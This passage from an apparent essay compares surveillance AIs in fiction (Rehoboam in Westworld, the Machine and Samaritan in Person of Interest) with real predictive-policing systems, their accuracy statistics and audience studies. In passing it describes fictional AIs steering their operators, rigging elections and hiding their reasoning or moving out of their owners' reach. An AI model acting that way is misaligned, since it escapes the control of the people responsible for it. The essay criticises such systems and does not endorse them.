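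In the episode "Genre", Dolores sends everyone their files. People learn what Rehoboam predicts for their careers, marriages and deaths, and riots break out around the world. Their anger is understandable, but the release is careless. A person who reads on a train that an AI expects her to kill herself needs help, and Dolores has arranged none. Rehoboam has also been shaping these lives for years, so a bleak forecast may result more from its decisions than from anything about the reader.

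Serac turns out to be taking orders from Rehoboam through an earpiece. In the season finale, Caleb gets control of the system and tells it to erase itself, although it predicts that civilization will collapse without it. He can test that prediction only by taking the risk. Cities are burning as the season ends. Exposing Rehoboam ends its plan for people but doesn't protect them from later control. In the fourth season, they get only a few years of freedom before an android infects them with a parasite and begins to control them by sound.

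### Batman's telephones

The surveillance system in *The Dark Knight* (2008), which Nolan wrote with his brother Christopher, is much more limited. Batman makes every phone in Gotham send out high-pitched sound and pick up the echoes, which gives him a moving picture of the city. The phones also listen for the Joker's voice. The system only has to find the Joker, not predict whether he will become a criminal, because he has already killed many people and promised to kill more.

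Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that in some Batman comics a similar system spies mainly on the hero's own allies. He found it more interesting to turn a consumer product against its owners. He called the phone "a total Trojan horse" that records where people are and how fast they are moving, though they think of it as a little servant. His interest in such systems went back to his childhood in England, where he saw security cameras everywhere.

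Lucius Fox (Morgan Freeman), who runs Batman's company, learns about the system only when it is ready. Batman has set it up so that only Fox can operate it, so Batman needs the help of someone who thinks it is wrong. Fox agrees to help this once and says he will resign if the machine stays. Samaritan's operator, by contrast, was the person most eager to use it.

Batman uses the sonar system to find the Joker, who has disguised his hostages as gunmen and his gunmen as hostages. Police marksmen are about to shoot the hostages, but Batman sees the trick through the sonar and stops them. Afterward, Fox types his name into the system, as Batman had told him to, and it destroys itself.

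Destroying the surveillance system keeps Batman and his successors from finding other uses for it, but Gotham's people never learn that he used their phones for surveillance, so they can't complain or ask who will stop him from building another. Nolan called the system a "devil's bargain" and hoped that the government worried about such things as much as Batman and Fox do. In the film, though, Fox discusses it with Batman only briefly, after Batman has already built it.

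The film ends with a second, longer-lasting secret. Harvey Dent, the city's admired prosecutor, has become a murderer, and Batman takes the blame for his killings so that people won't lose hope. In the sequel, *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012), the city has used Dent's reputation to pass a law that keeps a thousand men in prison without parole. The truth comes out eight years later, when a terrorist named Bane reads it aloud outside the prison and then frees the prisoners.

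## How real crime prediction compares

Police departments began using software to forecast crime around the time *Person of Interest* premiered. One early trial started in Los Angeles on November 7, 2011, less than seven weeks after the first episode. The software forecast where burglaries and car thefts would happen but had no information about who would commit them. Chicago soon began scoring people, which is closer to what the Machine does. A wrong forecast about a person can send police to an innocent person's home, which is more serious than sending a patrol car down a quiet street.

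### Burglaries as aftershocks

The best-known software for forecasting places was PredPol. It relied on a pattern that criminologists had noticed long before, that a burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Earthquakes behave similarly, since each one raises the chance of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, borrowed a formula that seismologists use. They divided the policing area into squares 150 meters on a side and calculated the expected rate of crime in each square at time t:

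λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μ, is the square's background crime rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum adds to that rate for each earlier crime in the square, at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how fast the effect fades. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting because each event raises the expected rate of further events.

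Suppose a square normally has one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01 a day, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Just after a burglary, the formula adds 0.02 to the daily rate, which triples it. Ten days later the addition has shrunk to about 0.007, and after a month it is almost gone. In total, the burglary adds 0.2 expected crimes, or one for every five burglaries.

Nobody can observe which burglary set off which, so the software starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and calculates how likely each earlier crime is to have triggered each later one. It uses these probabilities to improve the guess, then repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Every morning it ranks the squares and puts the top 20 on a map. The Machine looks for a cash withdrawal or a telephone call that reveals someone's plan, but this formula uses only the type, time and address of past crimes.

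### Two kinds of map in Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues tested the formula against professional crime analysts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, an analyst and the software separately chose the squares to patrol, usually 20 for each 12-hour shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers would get. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days. On days when officers had the software's map, 4.2 percent of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars that occurred while they were using it happened inside its squares, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' maps.

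The software also did better in Kent, England, where the police compared the two methods without sending out patrols. In one Kent division, the software's squares contained 9.8 percent of the crimes, compared with 6.8 percent for the analyst's. The analyst spent three or four hours a day on the task and worked mainly from information about known offenders, such as where they lived and worked, while the software used no information about people.

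It is less certain whether the maps reduced crime. The paper reports that patrols following the software reduced crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols following the analysts had no statistically significant effect. These figures come from comparing days when officers spent more time in the squares with days when they spent less. The map was chosen at random, but patrol time was not. Officers patrolled the squares when they had spare time, and they have more of it on days with little crime, so longer patrols could coincide with less crime even if the patrols deterred nobody. The difference between the two estimated effects is also smaller than its margin of error.

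A simpler comparison relies only on the random assignment of maps to days. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the 62 days with the software's maps and 347 on the 62 days with the analysts' maps. The software may still have helped, because both groups of days had patrols and a difference of a few percent would be hard to detect in so small a sample. But the trial supports the claim about accuracy much better than the claim about reducing crime. Two of the paper's authors had founded PredPol, and they and three other authors disclosed that they held stock in it.

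### 23,631 forecasts in Plainfield

The Los Angeles percentages give the share of crimes that fell inside the squares, but an officer sent to a square may care more about the share of squares that have a crime. In the Southwest division, the software marked about 4,700 squares on days when officers were using the analysts' maps instead, and 46 crimes happened inside them. At least 99 squares in 100 therefore had no crime of the kind forecast, even though the software's squares contained more than twice the share of crimes that the analyst's did.

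The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police. A forecast counted as correct if the predicted type of crime happened in the predicted place at any time during a shift of more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 forecasts, or under half a percent, were correct. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

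Plainfield was a good place for the test because its police barely used the software. Where officers follow the forecasts and a predicted crime doesn't happen, they may have scared the burglar away. Precrime has the same problem in *Minority Report*. In Plainfield, patrol cars had passed through only 129 of the forecast locations, apparently by coincidence, and the reporters excluded those from the test.

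The low score was almost inevitable because the software made about 80 forecasts a day, while the police never received more than 22 reports of crime of any type in one day. Even if every reported crime had matched a different forecast, nearly three quarters of that day's forecasts would have been wrong. Victims also report fewer than half of crimes, so some forecasts that looked wrong may have been right. The Markup didn't test how well an officer marking a map by hand would have done. Its figures show that a single forecast was of very little use to Plainfield, but they don't contradict the finding that the software chose squares better than analysts in Los Angeles did.

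Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that the money his department paid PredPol, $20,500 for the first year, might have been better spent on a summer mentoring program for children. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a larger company, hired its engineers but said it had not bought the prediction code.

Police forecasts of where crime will happen can also be used to improve a place instead of patrolling it, which puts no one under suspicion if the forecast is wrong. The police in Newark, also in New Jersey, used a different method, which compares where crimes happen with how people use the land, and found that many assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organization then used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

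### How patrols change the data

A forecast can also be wrong without the police ever noticing. In a **feedback loop**, officers go where the software sends them and find crimes there, and those crimes go into the data for the next forecast.

In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published crime-prediction formula on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. The formula kept choosing the same neighborhoods, and its forecasts moved away from the researchers' estimate of where people actually used drugs, which they based on a national health survey. The Markup (2021) reported that the formula would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, but noted that the researchers had to simulate the forecasts because they did not have the company's real ones. PredPol has replied to such criticism that its software uses no data about race, which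 is a weak defense if the police records already reflect where officers chose to look.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how the loop works with a simple model. One officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B, and has an urn of red and black balls. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols A if it is red or B if it is black. Whenever the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same color goes into the urn. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, and the chances of finding a crime are λ_A and λ_B, the next new ball is red with probability

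n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

A fair estimate would depend only on the crime rates, but this one also depends on the numbers of balls, because the officer finds crimes only where he is sent. Suppose the neighborhoods have equal crime, but the urn starts with 90 red balls and 10 black ones because earlier officers mostly patrolled A. The next new ball will be red nine times out of ten, so the old imbalance tends to continue.

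If the rates differ even slightly, the area with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. With a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and 11 percent in B, B should get only about 52 percent. With rates this close, though, an urn that started out even would need billions of new balls to become 90 percent black, unless chance sped up the process. The problem appears much sooner if the gap is wider or the system discards old records. In simulations with the Oakland data, the area with the most recorded drug crime should have received 56.7 percent of the police in a comparison with the second area, but it ended up with all of them.

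The feedback loop is weaker for crimes that victims report, because a stolen car is recorded whether or not an officer was nearby. The Los Angeles trial covered such crimes, so Lum and Isaac's result for drugs doesn't directly apply to it. Ensign and colleagues found that adding residents' reports reduced the error but didn't remove it.

They also proposed that if officers spend 90 percent of their time in A and 10 percent in B, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B. If the two places have equal crime, officers will find nine crimes in A for every one in B, and after the discards their discoveries will add equally to both totals. In the simulations this brought the forecasts close to the right shares, but only on the assumption that officers and residents notice crime equally well everywhere.

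The Machine avoids this loop because it listens to all of New York, wherever Reese is. Real police departments know most about the people and streets they already watch.

### Chicago's list

In 2012 the Chicago police began to estimate which people would be involved in a shooting. Their Strategic Subject List scored a person's risk of becoming a "party to violence," which meant either the victim of a shooting or the offender. Like Finch's numbers, the score didn't distinguish between the two.

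In *Person of Interest*, Finch sends Reese to find out whether the person is a likely victim or perpetrator. In Chicago, how police treated someone on the city's predictive policing list depended largely on which program received the name. Officers could visit people to warn them and offer social services, but commanders could also use a score when choosing repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) recounts his case.

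*Predictions put into practice* (2016) reports a study of the 2013 pilot by researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute. They compared the 426 people then on the list with similar people who were not on it, matching the two groups on age, criminal history, social connections and other factors. The people on the list were just as likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, so the program had not protected them. Homicides in the city were already falling before the pilot, and the list didn't make them fall faster.

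Chicago's "Heat List" brought the people on it more attention from the police. The paper, quoted at length in mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016), reports that 77 percent of them had at least one recorded police contact over the following year, with an average of 8.6. They were 50 percent more likely than the comparison group to have such a contact, and also more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers with an unsolved shooting may have used the list to look for suspects, although the program was meant to keep people from getting shot.

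The Chicago Police Department (2016) objected that RAND had studied the first version of the list, although the fifth was already in use, and had never tested the accuracy of the predictions. Both points were fair. The study shows that the police did not prevent shootings with the list, but even an accurate list would have failed if commanders did not know how to use it.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that later versions of the list didn't get the evaluation that might have settled the matter. By July 2018 the list had grown from 426 people to 399,412, because everyone arrested within a four-year period received a score. An arrest for speeding could be enough, but someone who had been shot and never arrested had no score. Some records showed people committing crimes after they had died.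 The police left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019.

Arrests raised a person's score even if a court later acquitted them. One police commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for only 16.3 percent. Every sworn officer could look up the scores. Staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had them, but the sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had all received some. Chicago's officials seem to have been careless more often than malicious.

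Chicago ended the program on November 1, 2019, after spending $3.8 million in federal grants.

### Who will be shot

The closest real counterpart to the Machine is a Chicago model described in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022). It was built to predict who would be shot rather than who would do the shooting, because records of victims are much more complete. Nearly everyone with a gunshot wound goes to a hospital, and Illinois hospitals must report it. Chicago police, however, made an arrest in fewer than half of homicides and fewer than one in ten nonfatal shootings, so a model trained on arrests would mostly predict whom the police arrest.

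The researchers used 20 years of police records on 643,975 people and gave the model 1,411 facts about each one. These included age, home area, past arrests, past injuries, and the arrests and injuries of people involved in the same incidents. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. The researchers developed it on earlier periods, then tested it on 327,181 people over 18 months starting in April 2018. This avoids the common mistake of judging a forecast by data used to make it.

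Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) were shot within the 18 months, which is 106 times the citywide rate. That is a remarkable result for such a rare event, and much better than anything the Plainfield software achieved. But the other 417 were not shot, and the 83 made up only 2 percent of Chicago's 4,244 shooting victims in that period. A third of all the victims had too little contact with the police to get a prediction.

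Reese can watch one stranger for a few days, but with this list he would have to guard six people for a year and a half to be present when one of them was shot. The model selects people whose lives resemble those of earlier victims. It doesn't detect plots, so Reese wouldn't know who might shoot them or why.

The researchers also checked whether the model overestimated the danger to Black residents, whom the police stop and arrest more often. On average it did not, and the predicted victims closely matched the real ones by race, age and sex. Some uses of the list could still be unfair. For example, choosing only the people at the very top would leave out nearly all women, even though some victims are women.

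A simple formula with ten facts about each person found 419 of the victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest, and the full model found 486. Most of the predictive power therefore came from a few plain facts. The police records contain nothing about what a person is planning this week, so there is no reason to think a larger model using the same records would match the Machine.

Heller and colleagues argue that the predictions should be used to offer people help, not to direct the police, since a person who was never going to be shot loses little by receiving a job or therapy. They calculate that a program that halved the risk for the 500 people at highest predicted risk would pay for itself if it cost up to $190,900 a person.

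In an experiment called READI Chicago, a related model picked out men at high risk, and community organizations invited them to join a program without identifying them to the police. Outreach workers also recommended men they knew. Serious violence fell among the men whom the workers recommended and the model also rated as high risk, but there was no such benefit among the other men the workers recommended. The combination worked better than either method alone, and it somewhat resembles Finch's arrangement, in which human judgment follows a forecast. The program was voluntary, whereas most people whose numbers Finch receives can't refuse his intervention.

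### Eight million people and 400 killings

Even a much better model would have trouble doing what the Machine does, because planned killings are rare. The **base rate** of an event is how common it is in the whole population. If a city of 8 million people has 400 killings a year, each with one victim, the base rate is 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose a system catches 99 percent of future victims and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Most people would call that extremely accurate. Over a year, its results would look like this:

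| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People who will be killed | 396 | 4 |
| Everyone else | about 8,000 | about 7,991,600 |

The system flags about 8,396 people, of whom 396 are really in danger, so fewer than 5 percent of its alarms are right. The same calculation in general form is

share of alarms that are right = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, s is the share of victims the system catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags. Catching the last four victims would barely change the result. To be right half the time, the system would have to reduce f from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000.

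Finch would get 23 numbers a day from this system, and on an average day only one would belong to someone in danger. He and Reese could not investigate them all. The calculation also understates the false alarms, because it gives each person only one chance a year to be wrongly flagged, while the Machine reassesses everyone continuously. If it made the same 0.1 percent error every day, it would produce 8,000 false alarms a day.

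Of the 500 people Heller's model ranked at highest risk, 16.6 percent were shot. That is better than 5 percent but far less accurate than the imaginary system. Its accuracy was higher partly because its task was easier. The model covered only people with recent police records and counted anyone shot over 18 months, including survivors. Each of these choices raises the base rate, which was about 1 in 115 among the people covered. The model also flagged only the few people whose risk stood out, which improved its accuracy but missed most victims.

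A 5 percent chance of being right may be good enough or terrible, depending on how the prediction is used. If the city offers 8,396 people a better lock and somebody to talk to, it spends some money and may save many lives. If it jails them, it imprisons about 20 innocent people for every real case. Reese's method falls in between, because he breaks into homes and listens to phone calls. Viewers accept this largely because the writers make every number lead to a real crime, and he would seem much less heroic if 19 out of 20 were false alarms.

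### Forecasting people in 2025 and 2026

PredPol and Chicago's list are gone, but governments haven't given up on predicting which people will commit crimes. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch disclosed documents about a British Ministry of Justice study of whether data from the police and other official sources could identify people at risk of committing murder. The study was first called the Homicide Prediction Project, but the ministry later gave it a milder name about sharing data to improve risk assessment. The ministry said the work was only research and concerned people with criminal convictions. Statewatch argued that the data also covered victims and other people who had sought help, and that it would carry over the bias in police records.

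Research of this kind isn't the same as a program that sends officers to people's homes, and Heller's work shows that it can be worth doing. But the British study was about predicting who will kill. That is harder than predicting who will be shot, because killers are even rarer, and more dangerous, because the natural users of the predictions were the police and probation services rather than a charity offering help.

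In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 British police forces had used some form of predictive software. Most of it predicted where crime would happen, and fewer forces used it to score individuals. Wood compares the report with *Minority Report* and highlights its finding that people have no real way to learn how these systems use their data, correct mistakes or opt out. Dana could do none of these things when a hidden system lost her job application.

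The European Union has gone further than Britain. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or character traits. The police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts connected with a crime. The law would forbid using AI to flag a man solely because of his age, debts and neighborhood, but might allow it if he had also been seen buying a gun illegally.

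The reach of the ban depends largely on the word "solely." A police force could add one fact from a case file to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies, so courts will have to decide how much a fact must contribute. The ban does not cover predicting victims, which the Act treats as a high-risk use that is lawful under certain conditions. European law therefore distinguishes between forecasting victims and forecasting offenders, much as Heller and colleagues do. The Machine would be hard to classify because its numbers include both victims and offenders. It also relies on evidence of planning, which is more than a profile. The Act would probably not apply to the relevant list, because it exempts systems used only for national security.

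A law on paper may not change much in practice. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six surveillance and prediction systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found the same features that make abuse possible in both democracies and dictatorships, though in different combinations, where they had expected large differences. These features included gaps in the law and human reviewers who didn't do their job. A system split among many agencies and companies could also escape oversight because nobody was clearly responsible for it. The study covered only six systems, chosen partly because the public already knew a good deal about them, so it can't show how common these problems are. But its findings cast doubt on Finch's assumption that the main danger is one powerful owner, since Chicago's scores also spread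 through several offices without anyone keeping track.

### What only the Machine can do

Chicago's scores mixed victims with offenders, and McDaniel was on a list he had never heard of, so parts of Finch's arrangement have existed. None of the crime-prediction programs described here has the following features:

- The Machine detects a particular plan. Real programs estimate a risk from past events, and Heller's model would not notice if somebody hired a killer yesterday.
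- Its warnings usually come within days of the crime. Chicago's forecasts covered 18 months.
- It is almost never wrong, although it watches millions of people and looks for a very rare event.
- It covers people with no police record. Diane Hansen, the prosecutor who led a gang of corrupt detectives, would have had no score in Chicago because nobody had arrested her.
- It hides its data and reasoning even from the government that owns it. Chicago let every sworn officer look up the scores.
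- It can judge how a forecast will affect the people who receive it, and choose whom to tell. The Chicago police sent out scores without guidelines, and other agencies decided for themselves what to do with them.
- It can act on its own forecasts by hiring helpers, changing a plane ticket or moving itself out of its owners' reach.

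## Do these stories make secret surveillance look acceptable?

The features that no real program has also make the Machine easy to like, and some scholars think the series makes real surveillance look better than it is. Grondin (2014), in *Publicizing the US National Security State through Entertainment*, took a more generous view while the series was still running. Grondin argued that television dramas about national security can condone practices such as torture but can also prompt criticism of them. To Grondin, *Person of Interest* seemed to be one of the critical dramas, a dystopia that "almost anticipated PRISM."

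### A city where no one is safe

*The Discourse of Fear in American TV Fiction* (Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez, 2016) makes the most detailed case against *Person of Interest*, covering its first four seasons. It draws on the sociologist Frank Furedi, who argues that since September 11 people have worried less about whether a disaster is probable than whether it is possible. People who think this way have no time to gather evidence or hold trials, and will accept almost anything in exchange for protection. The series suits this outlook, since every number means that something terrible is about to happen. Its characters say that "no one is safe", that there is no point in fighting the technology, and that New York has a killing every 18 hours.

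One killing every 18 hours is about 487 a year, close to New York's real total in 2011. Among eight million people, that is a yearly risk of roughly one in 16,000. Thriller writers have little reason to mention that risk, because "every 18 hours" is much more frightening, though both figures describe the same murder rate.

Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez also think the series encourages viewers to suspect everybody, because any number may belong to a killer. In one episode, a family man who has lost his government job is set up to look like a potential murderer, and even his wife wonders if he is a terrorist. But their own count weakens this argument. They found 16 victims and 7 aggressors in the first season, and 20 victims and only one perpetrator in the third, so a viewer who judged strangers by the third season would expect them to need help.

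The count fits their other argument better, that ordinary people in the series can do very little for themselves. Most of the victims are terrified and desperately grateful, while the heroes have money, data or military training. According to the article, the main characters never consider activism, political action or moving to a more open country, though Reese does advise a young sailor to say no if the CIA tries to recruit him.

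Simon Lee's story, which the article doesn't discuss, is even stronger evidence, because he is the one citizen who discovers the stolen election and he ends up believing he imagined it. Detective Carter's story is evidence on the other side, because she brings down a ring of corrupt police officers with the team's help. So is the fifth season, which was still airing when the article was written, because Harper Rose and two other people the team saved become rescuers themselves. But they work secretly for the Machine, so the public still has no say in what it does.

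Trapero-Llobera comes close to the opposite conclusion. She values the series for showing how citizens unknowingly help to build a surveillance state, and thinks that reflecting on this can make viewers more aware and more able to act. She has a point, because a character's helplessness doesn't have to pass to the viewer. Winston Smith loses completely in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but few readers take the novel as advice to give in. All three scholars are interpreting the series, though, and none of them asked viewers what they made of it.

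### "Posing questions, not supplying answers"

In 2013 Nolan told Smithsonian magazine that some people had called *Person of Interest* a defense of PRISM, just as some had seen *The Dark Knight* as defending George W. Bush. He thought both ideas were ridiculous and described the series as "a great mechanism for posing questions, not supplying answers." *What Would Jack Bauer Do?* (2019) discusses the series in similar terms, drawing on the "cultural forum" theory that television airs competing views of a problem without settling it.

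Nolan and Plageman didn't talk like defenders of the NSA. Plageman thought convenience had made people less capable of outrage, and he wanted the series to dramatize why they should care. Nolan pointed out that people notice when a government takes away their right to assemble or speak, but may not learn that they have lost their privacy until it is too late.

Yet he also said that the series treats the surveillance state as a given and that "you're not stuffing the genie back in the bottle." Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez object to this sense of inevitability. The series deals with who should control the Machine and what limits it should have, but for most of its run it hardly touches on whether anyone should have built it. When the Machine finally raises that question, it simulates a world without itself and finds that Samaritan would exist anyway.

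The history of Total Information Awareness partly supports both sides. Congress ended the program, so public opposition can work. But the NSA kept most of its components, so Nolan had reason to doubt that such technology goes away.

### The false alarms that viewers never see

By 2023 Grondin had become more critical. In *Person of Interest as Media Technology of Surveillance*, Grondin and Hogue (2023) argue that the series repeats the hype about big data as a cure-all and makes surveillance seem ordinary. They say the series could have helped people examine the politics of algorithmic surveillance, but it is too uncritical about AI's ability to detect security risks.

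In *Person of Interest*, Reese mistakes Diane Hansen for a victim, and government agents misunderstand why they have received Owen Matthews's number. The Machine itself goes badly wrong only after an attack, when Decima has infected it with a virus or Samaritan has nearly destroyed it. Viewers therefore learn to blame failures on people and sabotage, although forecasting would be the weakest part of any real system.

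With a realistic predictor, most of the numbers Finch receives in *Person of Interest* would be false alarms. Even one or two episodes about a false alarm would have shown viewers how surveillance harms the people it wrongly picks out. Instead, the crime in each episode always seems to justify the intrusion.

Repetition also makes the heroes' methods familiar. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez mention a scene in Glenn Greenwald's book about Snowden, *No Place to Hide*, in which two reporters at a sensitive meeting know that the government can remotely switch on phones and laptops to eavesdrop. Finch's team eavesdrops this way in almost every episode, and the scholars suspect some viewers think the technology is fictional.

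*Serial Surveillance*, an article on recent television, examines how series use surveillance to move the story around in time. In *Person of Interest*, many flashbacks appear as recordings from the Machine's archive, so viewers get to know Finch and Reese partly through footage that neither man agreed to share.

Samaritan is the best evidence against Grondin and Hogue's view that Person of Interest advertises big data, because it uses the same kind of data as the Machine to rig elections and kill people. But Samaritan, like the Machine, is very good at detection. The series spends much more time on the danger of a wicked AI with access to everyone's data than on a well-meaning one that is usually wrong, which is closer to what real police departments have bought.

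### Vigilance

Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, liked the series a good deal. He called it "the best possible kind of homework" and said it brought the group's everyday concerns to a popular audience. But some episodes made him cringe, and he was glad the writers had finished with what he called the silly "privacy terrorist" story.

He evidently meant Vigilance, the group that kidnaps Finch and puts him on trial. Its members say they are recovering the privacy the government stole from Americans, and they reject the word "terrorist." Their leader, Peter Collier, has a real grievance over his brother's death. But they murder people, and the group turns out to be Greer's creation, so its members have unknowingly been working for a company that wants more surveillance. Fernández Morales and Menéndez Menéndez consider this twist one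 of the main reasons not to see the series as a work of resistance.

The third season's other prominent opponent of government surveillance is Congressman McCourt, who has taken stock tips from the same company. Viewers therefore see surveillance opposed by a killer and a corrupt politician, and by hardly anyone like Maass. The real opponents of Total Information Awareness, who included civil liberties lawyers and a senator, got its funding stopped by lawful means. Lawful opposition exists in the background of the series, but the Supreme Court's surveillance case in the fourth-season finale matters to the plot mainly because it gives Control a reason to expect a bomb.

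Nolan seems to have wanted something more constructive. In October 2013, early in the third season, he told Smithsonian magazine that the writers were exploring a backlash against surveillance. He admitted that this might be wishful thinking, given the "slightly underwhelming" response to Snowden. He said he would have liked an aggressive debate in Congress, though he wasn't hoping for a revolution in the streets. A kidnapping is easier to dramatize than a congressional debate, which may explain why the writers chose one, but that doesn't make Vigilance a fairer picture of privacy campaigners.

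Still, the twist can be read as a criticism of the politics of fear. Greer stages a bombing, and a terrified senator gives him access to everyone's data within minutes. The scene could illustrate Furedi's argument. A viewer who remembers it might hesitate to support emergency powers after a real attack, but might also be more likely to believe that a real protest movement has a secret sponsor.

### Root's face and voice

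In *Terror TV and Person of Interest*, a short note on MediaCommons, a website for media scholars, one critic's view of the show changes with the fifth and final season. The critic had earlier found the show's picture of inescapable surveillance anything but reassuring. The season starts in the same spirit. Glitches disrupt the opening narration, Greer's voice tells viewers that they asked for this, and the screen relabels the heroes as threats. By the last two episodes, however, the Machine has taken on Root's appearance and voice. It recalls its moral education and teaches its helpers about noble sacrifice, to which the critic responds "Ugh!"

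The MediaCommons note argues that making the Machine feminine and sentimental restores the audience's trust in automated security. It cites Rebecca Adelman's writing on tearful female agents in counterterrorism stories. In the note's words, "We don't feel bad about these actions; we feel bad around them." The sadness makes the characters sympathetic but doesn't change the practice. The end of *Person of Interest* fits this description fairly well. Viewers mourn Root and Reese, and Shaw's smile at the payphone makes the Machine's return feel like a friend's, but nobody on screen is sorry for the pedestrians it has begun to scan.

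The objection to Root's voice is less convincing on its own. Root had been calling the Machine "she" since the third season, when Finch told her that her pronoun was "illuminating", so the writers knew she was projecting something onto it. Parke, in *I AM the Interface*, thinks the writers used Root thoughtfully to explore the merging of human and machine. Her voice is also that of a former contract killer. Samaritan speaks through a small boy, and that doesn't make it lovable. Viewers probably grow fond of the Machine mainly because it has spent five seasons saving people. That affection could make them less inclined to ask who authorized it, whatever voice it used.

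### What is known about audiences

No experiment or survey seems to have tested whether *Person of Interest* changed anyone's opinion of surveillance. The closest evidence is a poll about spy entertainment in general, described in *Real Spies, Fake Spies, NSA, and More* (Zegart, 2013). Zegart had the polling company YouGov question 1,000 Americans in October 2013, four months after Snowden's disclosures began.

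| Opinion | People who watched more spy fiction | People who watched less |
|---|---|---|
| Had a favorable view of the NSA (films) | 58% | 34% |
| Approved of its collection of phone and internet records (television) | 44% | 29% |
| Believed it was telling the truth about not listening to calls (television) | 23% | 15% |

These are large differences, but people who already like the NSA may choose to watch more spy stories. Zegart checked men and Democrats separately and found that frequent viewers in both groups still had a more favorable opinion of the agency. Sex and party don't seem to explain the whole difference, though age, military background or an interest in security might.

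Zegart later argued, in the Hoover Institution's *How Fake Spies Ruin Real Intelligence*, that the fiction could well be influencing opinion. She noted that law school applications jumped when *L.A. Law* was a hit, and that *Top Gun* helped the Navy recruit. These examples show that a drama can make a job attractive, but not that it can make people approve of a government program. The poll also grouped all kinds of spy stories together. *Person of Interest* shows the government murdering innocent people, so its regular viewers may think less of the NSA than fans of more patriotic series do.

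Zegart also thinks that spy fiction makes intelligence agencies seem more powerful and less accountable than they are, and that this feeds conspiracy theories. If she is right, a series about an all-seeing Machine could make some viewers more suspicious and others more accepting. These effects might cancel out in an average of the whole audience.

Experiments can better separate a show's effect on viewers from the tastes that led them to watch it, because the researchers decide who watches what. Kearns and Young (2017), in *If torture is wrong, what about 24?*, randomly assigned 150 people to watch a dramatic scene in which torture works, one in which it fails, or one without torture. Support for torture rose among those who saw it work. In their own summary, Kearns and Young reported that those who saw it fail supported it about as much as those who saw no torture.

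If surveillance drama works the same way, the weekly rescues in *Person of Interest* could make viewers more favorable to surveillance, and the occasional disaster would do little to reverse this. That would work against Nolan's hope of only posing questions. But the study was small, with about 50 people for each scene, and it was about torture rather than surveillance. One result also supports Trapero-Llobera. People who had watched a torture scene, whether or not the torture worked, were more likely to sign a petition about it, so a drama can move its audience to act as well as to approve.

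Research on crime drama suggests the same. Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, describes an experiment with *Law & Order* by the political scientist Diana Mutz and a colleague. It concludes that fiction can affect political attitudes because people watching for entertainment examine its claims less critically. The experiment measured only the short-term effect of a single program. Nobody knows whether the effects of all 103 episodes of *Person of Interest* would add up or mostly fade by the following week.

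A few people who worked on *Person of Interest* said it had affected them. Amy Acker, who played Root, told Maass that she now hesitated when her phone asked for her location. Sarah Shahi, who played Shaw, had become more aware of surveillance but was undecided about it. She said she had nothing to hide, "so that's fine", but also called it a total violation of privacy. Plageman, who ran the series, had tried more private ways of browsing the web, found that they slowed him down, and concluded that anyone who wants to stay connected has to give up some privacy. His experience suggests that awareness alone may not change much.

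Public opinion has shifted a little since the series ended. In a poll by YouGov (2025), 42 percent of Americans said they would sacrifice personal privacy if it resulted in less crime and terrorism, up from 35 percent in 2017. There is no reason to attribute the change to *Person of Interest*, but the poll question describes much the same trade as the series, since in both, the surveillance is assumed to work.

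### Watching it in 2026

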